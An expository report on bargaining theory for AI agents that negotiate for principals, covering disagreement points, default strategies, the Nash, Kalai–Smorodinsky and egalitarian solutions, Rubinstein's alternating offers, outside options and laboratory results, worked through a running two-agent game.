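# Default Strategies and Disagreement Points in Bargaining Between AI Agents

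## From default strategies to a disagreement point

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but have different preferences among the possible agreements. A buyer and a seller are in this position, and so are two computer programs that could divide a delivery round between them. Each party also has a default strategy, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The disagreement point is the list of what each party gets if they all carry out their default strategies. It matters even when the talks succeed, because no party has a reason to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than failure would.

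An AI agent usually bargains for a person or an organisation, called its principal. There is an old argument that game theory fits such agents better than it fits people. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, pointed out that people rarely decide in advance what to do in every contingency of a negotiation, whereas a programmer who writes a negotiating program does. They had hand-written programs in mind. Their description fits an agent built on a large language model less well, because nobody writes out its behaviour line by line, and its principal may have to guess what it will do when the talks break down.

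### A game for two agents

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan of action. If all players move once and at the same time, a strategy is just a move or a lottery over moves. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived such numbers from a person's preferences among gambles, so that the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their payoffs. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a payoff of −3 means only that the outcome is worse for that player than one with a payoff of 0, and two players who each get 3 are not necessarily equally pleased.

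Take two agents, Row and Column. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The payoffs come from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate. The names of the moves are new.

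Row does better with Bottom whatever Column does. Against Left it gets 5 instead of 4, against Middle 3 instead of 2, and against Right −3 instead of −4. Game theorists say that Bottom dominates Top, or that Top is a dominated strategy. Column's dominant move is Middle. If Row plays Top, Middle gives Column 5, while Left gives 4 and Right gives 2. If Row plays Bottom, Middle gives 3 and the other two moves give 2.

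Left to themselves, the agents play Bottom and Middle and get 3 each. This pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. Many games have several, and then each player has to guess which one the other has in mind. Row and Column do not have this problem, because each has a best move that does not depend on guessing what the other will do.

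Without its right-hand column, the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, invented the dilemma in 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Both agents prefer Top and Left, where each gets 4, to the equilibrium, where each gets 3, but each has a reason to deviate from Top and Left.

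The Prisoner's Dilemma has no move like Right. If Column switches from Middle to Right, Column loses 3 when Row plays Top and 1 when Row plays Bottom, while Row loses 6 in either case. Left is also never worse for Column than Right, so Column's only reason to choose Right would be its effect on Row.

### What the agents could agree on

Suppose now that Row and Column can sign a contract that a court or a piece of software will enforce. They could commit to Top and Left, which would be a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, meaning that at least one player gains and no player loses. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it exists.

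The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the agents could reach by agreement. It is larger than the six cells of the table because the agents can also agree to let a lottery decide between cells. A fair coin toss between Top-Left and Top-Middle, for example, gives Row an expected payoff of 3 and Column 4.5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein similarly let their software agents use a weighted coin to decide which agent takes which share of the work. With all such lotteries included, the feasible set of the Row and Column game is a four-sided figure with corners at (−4, 2), (2, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 2), including its interior.

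The equilibrium payoffs (3, 3) lie in the interior of this figure. The Pareto optimal deals that leave neither agent below 3 run along its upper edge, from (3, 4.5) through (4, 4) to (4.5, 3). Of these, Row prefers (4.5, 3) and Column prefers (3, 4.5). Each deal is better than the equilibrium for at least one agent, so the agents have a common interest in reaching some deal but opposed interests over which one.

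Side payments are transfers that move payoff from one player to another without loss. Money is the usual example, as long as each player's payoff rises roughly in step with the money it receives. Row and Column's highest total payoff is 8, which they get by playing Top and Left. With side payments, they can divide that 8 in any way they like, such as 5 for Row and 3 for Column. The deals that improve on (3, 3) then fill a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, the shape that Nash found for bargainers who have money. The surplus, which is the total payoff from the agreement minus the total at the disagreement point, is 8 − 6 = 2. Adding payoffs this way makes sense only if the two agents measure them in a common unit, which the arbitrary scales described above do not provide.

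### One default each, one disagreement point

A default strategy is what a player will do if no agreement is reached. It differs from a negotiating strategy, which covers what to offer and when to concede. The two can vary independently, so an agent that makes generous offers may still have a default that harms the other player.

If Row's default is Bottom and Column's is Middle, the disagreement point is (3, 3). These defaults are in equilibrium, since each is the best reply to the other, but the definition doesn't require that. Row has two moves and Column has three, so simple defaults can produce six disagreement points, one for each cell of the table. Randomised defaults can produce many others. For example, if Row's default is Bottom and Column's is to toss a fair coin between Middle and Right, the disagreement point is (0, 2.5).

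In this game, a player's disagreement payoff depends partly on the other player's default strategy. If Row's default is Bottom, Row's disagreement payoff is 5 when Column's default is Left, 3 when it is Middle and −3 when it is Right. Column's disagreement payoff also depends on Row's default, though it varies less. If Column's default is Middle, Column gets 5 when Row's default is Top and 3 when it is Bottom.

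The payoffs that the agents can guarantee themselves are also unequal. Column can secure 3 by playing Middle, whatever Row does, while Row can secure at most −3. At the equilibrium, however, each agent gets 3, and the upper edge of the feasible set above that point is symmetrical. The asymmetry comes entirely from Right, a move that neither agent expects Column to play. Whether Column can gain by threatening Row with Right as its default depends on whether Row would believe the threat.

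To predict what its agent will get if the talks fail, a principal needs to know, or guess, the other side's default as well as its own, because the outcome depends on both. Most of the theory makes the strong assumption that both sides know the disagreement point.

### Nash's two papers

In his 1950 paper on bargaining, Nash gives an example in which two people, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigned each object a value for each person. Bill's things are worth 12 to Bill and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack, so if they fail to agree, the payoffs are (12, 6). Under Nash's rule for picking one agreement, which economists now call the Nash bargaining solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill ends up with 24 and Jack with 11.

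The default here is for each boy to keep what he has, and neither can affect what the other keeps. Nash assumed throughout the paper that no action by one person, without the other's consent, affects the other's well-being. He could then set both payoffs from "no cooperation" to zero and measure gains from there. The assumption is reasonable for barter, but it rules out the Row and Column game, where Column can reduce Row's payoff by 6 without Row's consent.

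Three years later, Nash (1953) dropped the condition in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* and extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role. John Harsanyi described the change at the 1994 Nobel seminar as a step from fixed threats to variable ones. In this report's terms, players in the 1953 theory choose their default strategies, which the 1950 theory took as given.

Harsanyi also explained that, in this literature, players in a cooperative game can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, while players in a non-cooperative game can make neither. Real agents may not have both abilities in equal measure. For example, two companies' agents might be able to sign a contract that any court would uphold, yet be unable to commit to doing something costly and spiteful if there is no contract.

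### The conflict deal in automated negotiation

The payoff from failure was part of bargaining theory before Nash. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen treated each round of a negotiation as a choice between conceding and holding out at the risk of a breakdown. Under his rule, the player less willing to bear that risk makes the next concession.

The Row and Column game shows how the rule works. Suppose the disagreement point is (3, 3) and Column proposes Top and Left, for payoffs of (4, 4). Row proposes instead that Column play Left while Row plays Top with probability 60% and Bottom with probability 40%, which gives Row 4.4 and Column 3.2. Compared with its own proposal, Row loses 0.4 if it gives in and 1.4 if the talks collapse. Holding out is therefore better for Row only while the chance of a collapse is below 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. Column would lose 0.8 by giving in and 1 in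 a collapse, so it can tolerate a risk of up to 80%. Row can tolerate less risk, so it concedes next. Each agent's disagreement payoff affects its calculation by determining how much it would lose in a collapse.

Harsanyi later proved that two players who follow Zeuthen's rule reach the agreement that Nash's solution picks. This was useful to computer scientists, who wanted both a procedure that a program could run and a description of the outcome it should reach. Zlotkin and Rosenschein adopted Zeuthen's rule and Nash's solution for software agents with different designers and goals. They called the outcome of failed talks the "conflict deal", or simply "conflict", and like the disagreement point, it assigned each agent a payoff.

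Much of their work concerned tasks that each agent could complete alone. In one of their examples, two agents arrive at a post office, each with letters to deliver around a town, and can travel less by swapping some. If they fail to agree, each delivers its own letters. Similarly, two neighbouring families who fail to agree on a carpool each drive their own children to school. As with Bill and Jack, each side's disagreement payoff does not depend on the other side.

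The assumption fails as soon as one agent's actions affect what the other can achieve. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, gave the example of a couple with one car and two workplaces. The best plan for either of them alone is to take the car, but they cannot both take it. One agent's actions can also help the other. At the weekend the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and the wife empties it without any negotiation by driving to a baseball game. In cases like these, what an agent could achieve alone no longer indicates what it will get if the talks fail, because the other agent will be acting too.

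Zlotkin and Rosenschein responded by changing the baseline. They measured an agent's gain from the highest cost it would accept to reach its goal, instead of from the cost of reaching the goal on its own. For outright conflict, they stipulated that the world stays in its initial state if the agents fail to agree. A designer who controls the environment can impose such a rule by preventing every agent from acting after talks fail. Row and Column are under no such rule, so each of them makes a move when their talks fail.

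## How the disagreement point moves the agreed payoffs

The disagreement point (3, 3) narrows down what Row and Column might agree to but does not determine it. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from the feasible set, given the disagreement point. Such a rule can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree to, which is how Nash meant his own, or as a recommendation that an arbitrator could make (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*).

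### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. For two players with disagreement payoffs d_1 and d_2, it is the feasible payoff pair (x_1, x_2) that maximises (x_1 − d_1)(x_2 − d_2), subject to x_1 ≥ d_1 and x_2 ≥ d_2.

With the disagreement point at (3, 3), Row and Column each gain 1 at (4, 4), so the product of their gains is 1. At (3.5, 4.25), a little way along the edge in Column's favour, the product is 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, and it is the same at (4.25, 3.5). At the two ends of the edge, one agent gains nothing and the product is zero. The Nash solution maximises this product, so it is (4, 4).

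It is not obvious why anyone should care about a product. Nash's answer was to list four properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should have, and to prove that only this rule has all of them:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto optimal agreement.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the players swap places, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of one player's payoff scale changes the numbers but not the agreement behind them.
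- Contraction independence: if the players lose some agreements that they would not have picked anyway, they still pick the same one.

The running game shows how the proof works. If Row and Column could reach any pair of payoffs totalling 8 or less, with the disagreement point still at (3, 3), the problem would be symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would together require (4, 4). The real feasible set also contains (4, 4), and it lies inside this larger set because the payoffs at its corners total at most 8 (−2, 7, 8 and 7). Contraction independence therefore requires the agents to pick (4, 4) in the real game too.

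If the problem is asymmetric, we first rescale each player's utility so that both gain exactly 1 at the Nash solution, which scale invariance allows. No feasible pair of gains can then total more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and the Nash solution would give a product above 1, the maximum. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

The last axiom is the one people dispute. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) notes that Nash had misgivings about it by 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a loss of options can be biased against one player. Suppose a regulator bans every deal that gives Column more than 4. Column loses its best deals while Row can still hope for 4.5, yet the Nash solution stays at (4, 4).

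### Two rival rules

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that takes those hopes into account. It uses each player's aspiration payoff, the most that player could get from an agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The rule moves all players the same fraction of the way from their disagreement payoffs to their aspiration payoffs, as far as the feasible set allows. From (3, 3), both aspiration payoffs are 4.5, and the solution is (4, 4), which is two thirds of the way for each agent. After the regulator's ban, Column's aspiration payoff falls to 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts to about (4.13, 3.75).

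In this rule, the disagreement point is both the players' starting point and a limit on their aspirations, because neither player can hope for a deal that the other would refuse.

The simpler equal-gains rule, which Kalai set out in 1977 and economists usually call egalitarian, gives every player its disagreement payoff plus the largest possible equal gain. It also selects (4, 4) in the running game. Its weakness is that equal gains have no meaning unless the players' payoffs share a unit, so the rule violates scale invariance.

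Kıbrıs uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union to compare the rules. The two sides negotiate a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union, and both get 0 if the talks fail. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, all three rules give a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff doesn't change its preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give 1/2, but the equal-gains rule now gives 2/3. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t but the country is averse to risk, with a payoff of √t, the country does worse under every rule, with the tariff falling to 1/3 under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under the other two.

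Some rules don't use the disagreement point. The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs, which for Row and Column is (4, 4) whatever the disagreement point is. If Row could get 4.25 without a deal, it would refuse this outcome.

### A better default for one agent

Now suppose that Row's principal takes out insurance that pays only if the talks fail, so that Row's disagreement payoff rises while Column's stays at 3. (An outside option, which a player collects by leaving for good, can work differently.) The feasible set does not change. The three rules give:

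| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (3.5, 3) | (4, 4) | (4.12, 3.77) | (4.17, 3.67) |
| (4, 3) | (4.25, 3.5) | (4.25, 3.5) | (4.33, 3.33) |

Under Nash's rule, the first half unit of insurance does not raise Row's agreed payoff. The Nash solution stays at (4, 4), a corner of the feasible set, for any disagreement payoff of Row's between 2 and 3.5. Beyond that corner, Column loses 2 for every unit that Row gains, so moving past it raises the Nash product only when Row's disagreement payoff exceeds 3.5.

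### The formula with side payments

Side payments remove such corners. The feasible set then matters only through S, the largest total payoff the players can reach together. Let n be the number of players, d_i the disagreement payoff of player i, and Σd the sum of the disagreement payoffs.

Whatever the players agree to, as long as they don't waste anything, their gains add up to the surplus, S − Σd. The Nash solution divides this fixed sum so that the product of the shares is as large as possible. If two shares are unequal, evening them out raises the product (3 × 3 is more than 2 × 4), so at the maximum all shares are equal. Player i gets

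d_i + (S − Σd)/n.

The other two rules give the same result. Every player aspires to the whole surplus, so equal fractions of the gains they aspire to are equal gains.

Suppose three agents can produce 12 units together. If each gets nothing without an agreement, they end up with (4, 4, 4). If the first agent's disagreement payoff is 3 instead, the surplus falls to 9, each agent gains 3 over its disagreement payoff, and the result is (6, 3, 3). Raising the first agent's disagreement payoff by 3 raises its agreed payoff by 2 and lowers each of the others' by 1.

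With n players, raising a player's disagreement payoff by one unit raises its agreed payoff by (n − 1)/n. The player gains the whole unit but loses 1/n of it because there is less surplus to share. Lowering a rival's disagreement payoff by one unit raises the player's agreed payoff by 1/n, which gives players a motive to make failure worse for one another. With two players, both gains are one half. Row's insurance, which gained it nothing without side payments, now moves the agreed payoffs from (4, 4) to (4.25, 3.75).

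Another way to write the formula is S/n + d_i − (Σd)/n, which is an equal share of the total plus the amount by which the player's disagreement payoff exceeds the average. So if everyone's disagreement payoff rises by the same amount, the agreed payoffs don't change. Three agents sharing 12 units get (4, 4, 4) whether their disagreement payoffs are (0, 0, 0) or (3, 3, 3).

The formula assumes that every player has to consent. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies a bargaining game in which talks may break down after each failed round. Raising a player's disagreement payoff always raises its equilibrium payoff under unanimity, but can lower it under majority rule, plausibly because the player then demands more for its vote and the others can form a majority without it.

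### How solutions respond in general

Thomson's *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) examines how the agreement changes in an arbitrary feasible set when one player's disagreement payoff rises and the others' stay fixed. Under the best-known solutions, that player's agreed payoff either rises or stays the same. Row's first half unit of insurance, for example, leaves its agreed payoff unchanged. Rachmilevitch's *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* attributes to Livne (1989) a stricter requirement, that the player's agreed payoff must rise. The Nash solution fails this requirement in the running game.

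Thomson also considered whether a player whose default improves is the only one to gain. This must be so with two players and a Pareto optimal rule, because each can gain only at the other's expense, but with three players another player may gain too.

For example, suppose three agents share a computer for 24 hours. The computer can run a job that serves agents 1 and 2 equally, or a job that serves only agent 3, and each agent's payoff is the number of hours spent on its job. If every agent's disagreement payoff is 0, the Nash solution gives 16 hours to the joint job and 8 to agent 3's, because this split maximizes the product of the three payoffs (16 × 16 × 8). If agent 1's disagreement payoff rises to 12, the joint job gets about 19 hours and agent 3's about 5. Agent 2 also gains about 3 hours, although its own disagreement payoff is still 0.

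A partial settlement moves the disagreement point part of the way towards the final agreement. Under Nash's rule, this does not change the final agreement. Starting from (3, 3), Row and Column reach (4, 4), and they still reach (4, 4) if they first lock in (3.5, 3.5) and then bargain over the rest. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (Peters and van Damme, 1991) showed that this property can replace the disputed axiom of contraction independence in deriving the Nash solution.

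The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property. With the disagreement point at (3.5, 3), it gives payoffs of (4.12, 3.77), but if the agents first settle halfway and then apply the solution again, they end at (4.10, 3.80). The difference is small here, but it gives Column a reason to prefer bargaining in stages and Row a reason to refuse.

### When the disagreement point is uncertain

Now suppose neither agent knows Row's disagreement payoff yet. It is equally likely to be 2 or 4, while Column's is certain to be 3. The agents can settle now, using the expected disagreement point (3, 3), or wait until they learn Row's payoff.

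Under the equal-gains rule, settling now gives (4, 4). Waiting gives (3.33, 4.33) or (4.33, 3.33), an average of (3.83, 3.83), so both agents prefer to settle now. Under Nash's rule, settling now also gives (4, 4), but waiting gives (4, 4) or (4.25, 3.5), an average of about (4.13, 3.75), so Row would rather wait, but Column would rather settle now.

A rule satisfies "disagreement point concavity" if no player ever loses, on average, by settling early. The property comes from *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990). It is demanding, and Nash's rule does not satisfy it, as the example shows. *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2021) uses a weaker version to characterise Kalai's proportional solutions, in which the players' gains are always in a fixed ratio. The equal-gains rule is the case where that ratio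 is one to one. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterises a wider family of "linear" solutions that includes both the equal-gains rule and Nash's.

With side payments, this conflict over timing disappears, provided there is a surplus to share in every case. The agreed payoffs are then linear in the disagreement payoffs, so each player expects the same from waiting as from settling now based on the average disagreement payoffs. This assumes that the players agree on the odds, which is a strong assumption for two agents that know their own defaults better than each other's.

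### How people respond in the laboratory

The two-player formula predicts that if one person's disagreement payoff rises by a pound, that person should end up 50 pence better off and the other 50 pence worse off. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this by having pairs of people divide a sum of money. The experimenters drew both disagreement payoffs at random for each round. Participants knew these payoffs and the sum, and they faced changing opponents.

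Some participants played the Nash demand game, in which two people simultaneously name one amount each. If their demands total no more than the amount available, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. Other participants could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), people responded to disagreement payoffs about half as much as the theory predicts. The disagreement payoffs ranged from 5% to 45% of the sum being divided. In the demand game, an extra unit in a person's own disagreement payoff raised their agreed payoff by about 0.2, and an extra unit in the opponent's lowered it by slightly less. Together, the two effects were about 40% of the predicted size. When people could exchange offers freely, both effects were about 0.3, or 60% of the prediction. For example,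 suppose two people are dividing £10 and have disagreement payoffs of £4 and £2. The theory predicts £6 for the stronger party, while effects of 0.3 imply about £5.60 and effects of 0.2 about £5.40.

A simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets fits the main results better than inexperience or risk aversion does. The shortfall appeared in late rounds as well as early ones and persisted under moderate changes in the stakes, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain it. Risk aversion doesn't explain it either, because under the standard forms that Anbarci and Feltovich analysed, the two effects should still add up to at least one.

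Another candidate is the pull of the 50–50 split, which the 2017 experiment was designed to isolate. In it, 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen divided £10 in pairs. They earned their disagreement payoffs at 15 pence a word in a coding task, and the experimenters gave one member of each pair shorter words. In about a quarter of the pairings, one person earned more than £5 this way and would have lost money by splitting equally. The combined response, as a share of what the theory predicts, was:

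| | Demand game | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disagreement payoff above half | 27% | 67% |
| One disagreement payoff above half | 70% | 82% |

The 95% confidence interval around the 82% runs from 63% to 101%, so full exploitation of the disagreement point is possible but not established. When neither person had more than half to fall back on, equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% with free offers. These shares were 5% and 8% when one person had more than half to fall back on.

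The low figures in the demand game are partly explained by the theory's failure to pick out a single outcome. Any division of the full sum that gives both people at least their disagreement payoffs is an equilibrium of that game, and singling out the equal division of the surplus requires a further assumption. Two strangers who each get one try at guessing the other's demand have good reason to fall back on 50–50. Even so, they often guessed wrong, and only 62% of pairs in the demand game reached an agreement, compared with 80% of pairs who could exchange offers. Pairs that failed to agree received their disagreement payoffs.

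Results from other laboratories vary with the setting. In their review of earlier work, Anbarci and Feltovich calculate that participants in a 2007 experiment by Fischer, Güth and Pull showed roughly three quarters of the predicted response. Hoffman and Spitzer found in 1982 that many pairs split the money equally even though one person could have had around 80% of it without any agreement. Those participants bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the deal, so embarrassment may partly explain the equal splits.

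When a principal's agent bargains with people, each £1 increase in the agent's disagreement payoff is worth 20 to 30 pence to the principal, according to the 2013 estimates. A principal who relied on the formula would pay up to 50 pence for the same increase.

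## Disagreement payoffs and outside options

A principal that pays to improve its agent's fallback needs to know which kind of fallback affects the deal. Suppose a manufacturer's agent is negotiating a long-term contract with a supplier. While the talks continue, the manufacturer buys parts day by day at a higher price. It could also break off the talks and sign with a rival supplier. Buying day by day provides a disagreement payoff, which the manufacturer receives while there is no deal but one is still possible. Signing with the rival is an outside option, which a player can take only by leaving the negotiation for good.

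Negotiators call a fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The term fits the rival's contract most naturally, but it could also cover the daily purchases. It doesn't specify which of the two should serve as the disagreement payoff when the players share a surplus. Economists had to model the negotiation offer by offer to answer that question.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

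*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) presents the standard model, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal. The *ECO2030* lecture slides (Osborne, 2018) build up to this game from shorter ones. Suppose Row and Column are dividing 10 units, Row proposes first, and neither gets anything without a deal.

With only one round, a refusal ends the game. Column gains by accepting any positive amount, so Row can keep almost all of the 10 units. Column might announce that it will refuse anything below 5, but once Row has offered 1, Column would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat. Game theorists rule out such threats by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach.

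With two rounds, Column can refuse Row's offer and make the final proposal itself. If a unit is worth the same in both rounds, Column gets all 10. If a unit in the second round is worth only 0.9 of a unit in the first, the 10 units Column could get by waiting are worth 9 in the first round. Row therefore offers 9 and keeps 1, and Column accepts.

Rubinstein's game has no last round. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer, so it accepts only if the offer is worth at least 0.9 of a proposer's share. If that share is x, then x + 0.9x = 10, so the proposer gets about 5.26 and the other player 4.74. Row offers 4.74 in the first round, and Column accepts.

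There is no other subgame perfect equilibrium. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. Refusing an offer is worth between 0.9m and 0.9M to the responder, so the proposer gets between 10 − 0.9M and 10 − 0.9m. M − m is therefore at most 0.9(M − m), so it must be zero.

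As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and two equally patient players approach an equal split. If Row discounts the future at twice Column's rate, Row gets a third of the pie.

The result depends on what form the cost of delay takes. Rubinstein proved that if each round costs the players a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the pie, and the first proposer's cost is lower, the first proposer gets everything, however small the difference. The prediction also fails if the players can divide the pie only into coarse units. When two players split a dollar in whole cents and value next round's money at more than 99% of today's, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues judged in their survey that people usually notice a cent more readily than such a slight delay. That judgement is less reliable for software agents that exchange several offers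 a second.

### Delay or breakdown

Row and Column settle in Rubinstein's game because delay makes them worse off. They might also settle because they fear that something will end the talks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) modelled both motives in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. Each model has a single perfect equilibrium, and as the pressure to settle becomes very small, the agreement approaches the Nash bargaining solution. The two models use different disagreement points.

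If the players settle to avoid delay, the disagreement point is what they would get in an impasse that never ended. In Rubinstein's game, this is zero for both. In wage talks during a strike, it is what the workers and the firm each receive per day while the strike lasts. If Row and Column are negotiating over 10 units a day, and Row makes 3 a day without a deal while Column makes nothing, they split the surplus of 7 equally, so Row gets 6.5 and Column gets 3.5.

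Now suppose that waiting costs nothing, but every refusal carries a 10% risk that an outside event ends the talks. If that happens, Row gets 3 and Column gets nothing. When Column makes an offer, Row compares it with a 10% chance of 3 and a 90% chance of being the next proposer. In equilibrium, Row gets 6.68 if it proposes first and 6.32 if Column does. With a 1% risk, the figures are 6.52 and 6.48. As the risk shrinks, both approach 6.5, which is the Nash solution with the breakdown payoffs (3, 0) as the disagreement point.

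Both pressures are often present, and the survey gives a formula for this case when neither player earns anything during the talks. If λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ is a player's discount rate, the player's breakdown payoff is multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ). With both rates at 10% a month, Row's 3 counts as 1.5, and the agreement is (5.75, 4.25). If a breakdown is likely only in the distant future, it gives Row little leverage today.

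When players settle mainly to avoid delay, the more patient player gets a larger share of the surplus, so the standard Nash formula holds only if both are equally patient. Patience hardly matters when they settle mainly to avoid a breakdown in talks. The formula then applies unchanged, with payoffs that reflect each player's attitude to risk.

The analysis so far takes the impasse payoffs as fixed. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) instead has the players play a game in each period without a deal, and their moves determine their payoffs for that period. The paper shows that the negotiation can then have many perfect equilibria. An agent's actions while it waits for a deal can therefore be part of the bargaining.

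### Split the difference or deal me out

Neither model lets a player choose to leave. Economists who studied wage negotiations nevertheless often used the payoffs from leaving as the disagreement point. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton called this practice naive in *An outside option experiment* (1989). The practice amounts to "split the difference", which gives each player its outside option plus half of what remains. Their alternative, "deal me out", ignores an outside option unless it is worth more than the player would get without it.

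Suppose that Row and Column are dividing 10 units, are equally patient and earn nothing during an impasse. Row can leave for an outside option, while Column has none. If offers follow one another quickly, the two rules give:

| Row's outside option | Split the difference | Deal me out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (6.5, 3.5) | (5, 5) |
| 6 | (8, 2) | (6, 4) |

The argument for dealing Row out depends on whether Row would carry out a threat to leave. With an outside option of 3, Row could demand 6.5 and threaten to leave if Column refuses. But if Column does refuse, Row will stay, because continuing to bargain should bring it about 5. Column knows this, so the threat has no effect.

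An outside option of 6 is different, because Row would leave rather than accept 5. Column therefore has to offer 6 to reach a deal. Column has no reason to offer more, since Row would get only 6 by leaving, so Column keeps the other 4.

The rules also give different values for an improvement in the outside option. Under split the difference, each extra unit is worth half a unit to Row. Under deal me out, an extra unit is worth nothing until the outside option reaches 5, and a full unit after that. If deal me out is correct, a principal that follows split the difference will spend too much on improving a weak outside option and too little on improving a strong one.

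The effect of the insurance that raised Row's disagreement payoff from 3 to 3.5 depends on when it pays out. If it pays for every day without a deal, or after a breakdown that Row did not choose, it increases Row's share wherever side payments are possible. If it pays only when Row walks out, and Row would otherwise get 4 from the agreement, it does not help Row bargain, because leaving would still give Row only 3.5.

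*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) combines both kinds of fallback in one formula. The players maximise the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs, as Nash proposed, but consider only agreements that give each of them at least its outside option. An outside option therefore changes the agreement only if the player would otherwise get less than that option. For example, suppose Row and Column are splitting 10, and during an impasse Row makes 2 and Column makes nothing. They agree on (6, 4). An outside option of 5 for Row changes nothing, but one of 7 moves them to (7, 3). Ray and Vohra derive the formula from axioms, without modelling the offers, and it extends to groups of players who could leave together.

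### When a weak outside option matters

The deal-me-out argument depends on Row doing better by continuing to bargain than by leaving. A deadline can make further bargaining impossible. Suppose Column makes a single final offer. If Row refuses, it can only leave with 3 or get nothing, so Column has to offer 3. Without the outside option, Column could have offered almost nothing. If a coin toss decides which of them makes the final offer, Row gets 10 half of the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 6.5, as split the difference predicts.

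The order of moves matters too. In the argument above, Row can leave only after refusing an offer, so Column always has a last chance to keep Row from leaving. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues describe a 1987 result of Shaked's for a game in which a player can leave as soon as the other refuses its proposal. That player can then present an offer as final, but the other player believes this only in some equilibria, so the theory no longer predicts a single deal. Shaked was thinking of markets where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. Whether two software agents are in a similar position depends on their protocol, particularly on whether an agent can close the session right after a refusal.

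Even without such changes, the survey treats the matter as unsettled. It expresses concern that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a 1988 model, although the two models are not strictly comparable.

An outside option is often another trading partner, who also makes decisions. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with two possible buyers. If the good is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to the other, then under the deal-me-out logic the first buyer should get it for about 6. This happens when the players' strategies ignore the history of the talks. When strategies can depend on history, patient players can end up at any price from 5 to 10, and there can be costly delay or even a sale to the buyer who values the good less.

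Existing theories predict that when a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values the good, even a very small outside option for the buyer shifts a large part of the surplus to the seller. Without an outside option, buyers with low valuations wait for a lower price, and the seller eventually gives in. With one, those buyers leave early, so the seller can assume that anyone who stays is willing to pay more, and has less reason to cut the price. *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* tested this prediction in the laboratory and found no significant difference in earnings. The paper also proves that the predicted difference vanishes if a small fraction of buyers are optimistic about future price cuts.

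A player's own outside option can also hurt it. In Wickelgren's model in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a buyer with a low valuation signals it by responding slowly. If the seller can stop the talks and sell on a spot market, the buyer has less room to signal this way. Buyers with high valuations then become less willing to accept an offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off than it would be without the spot market.

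### What people do with outside options

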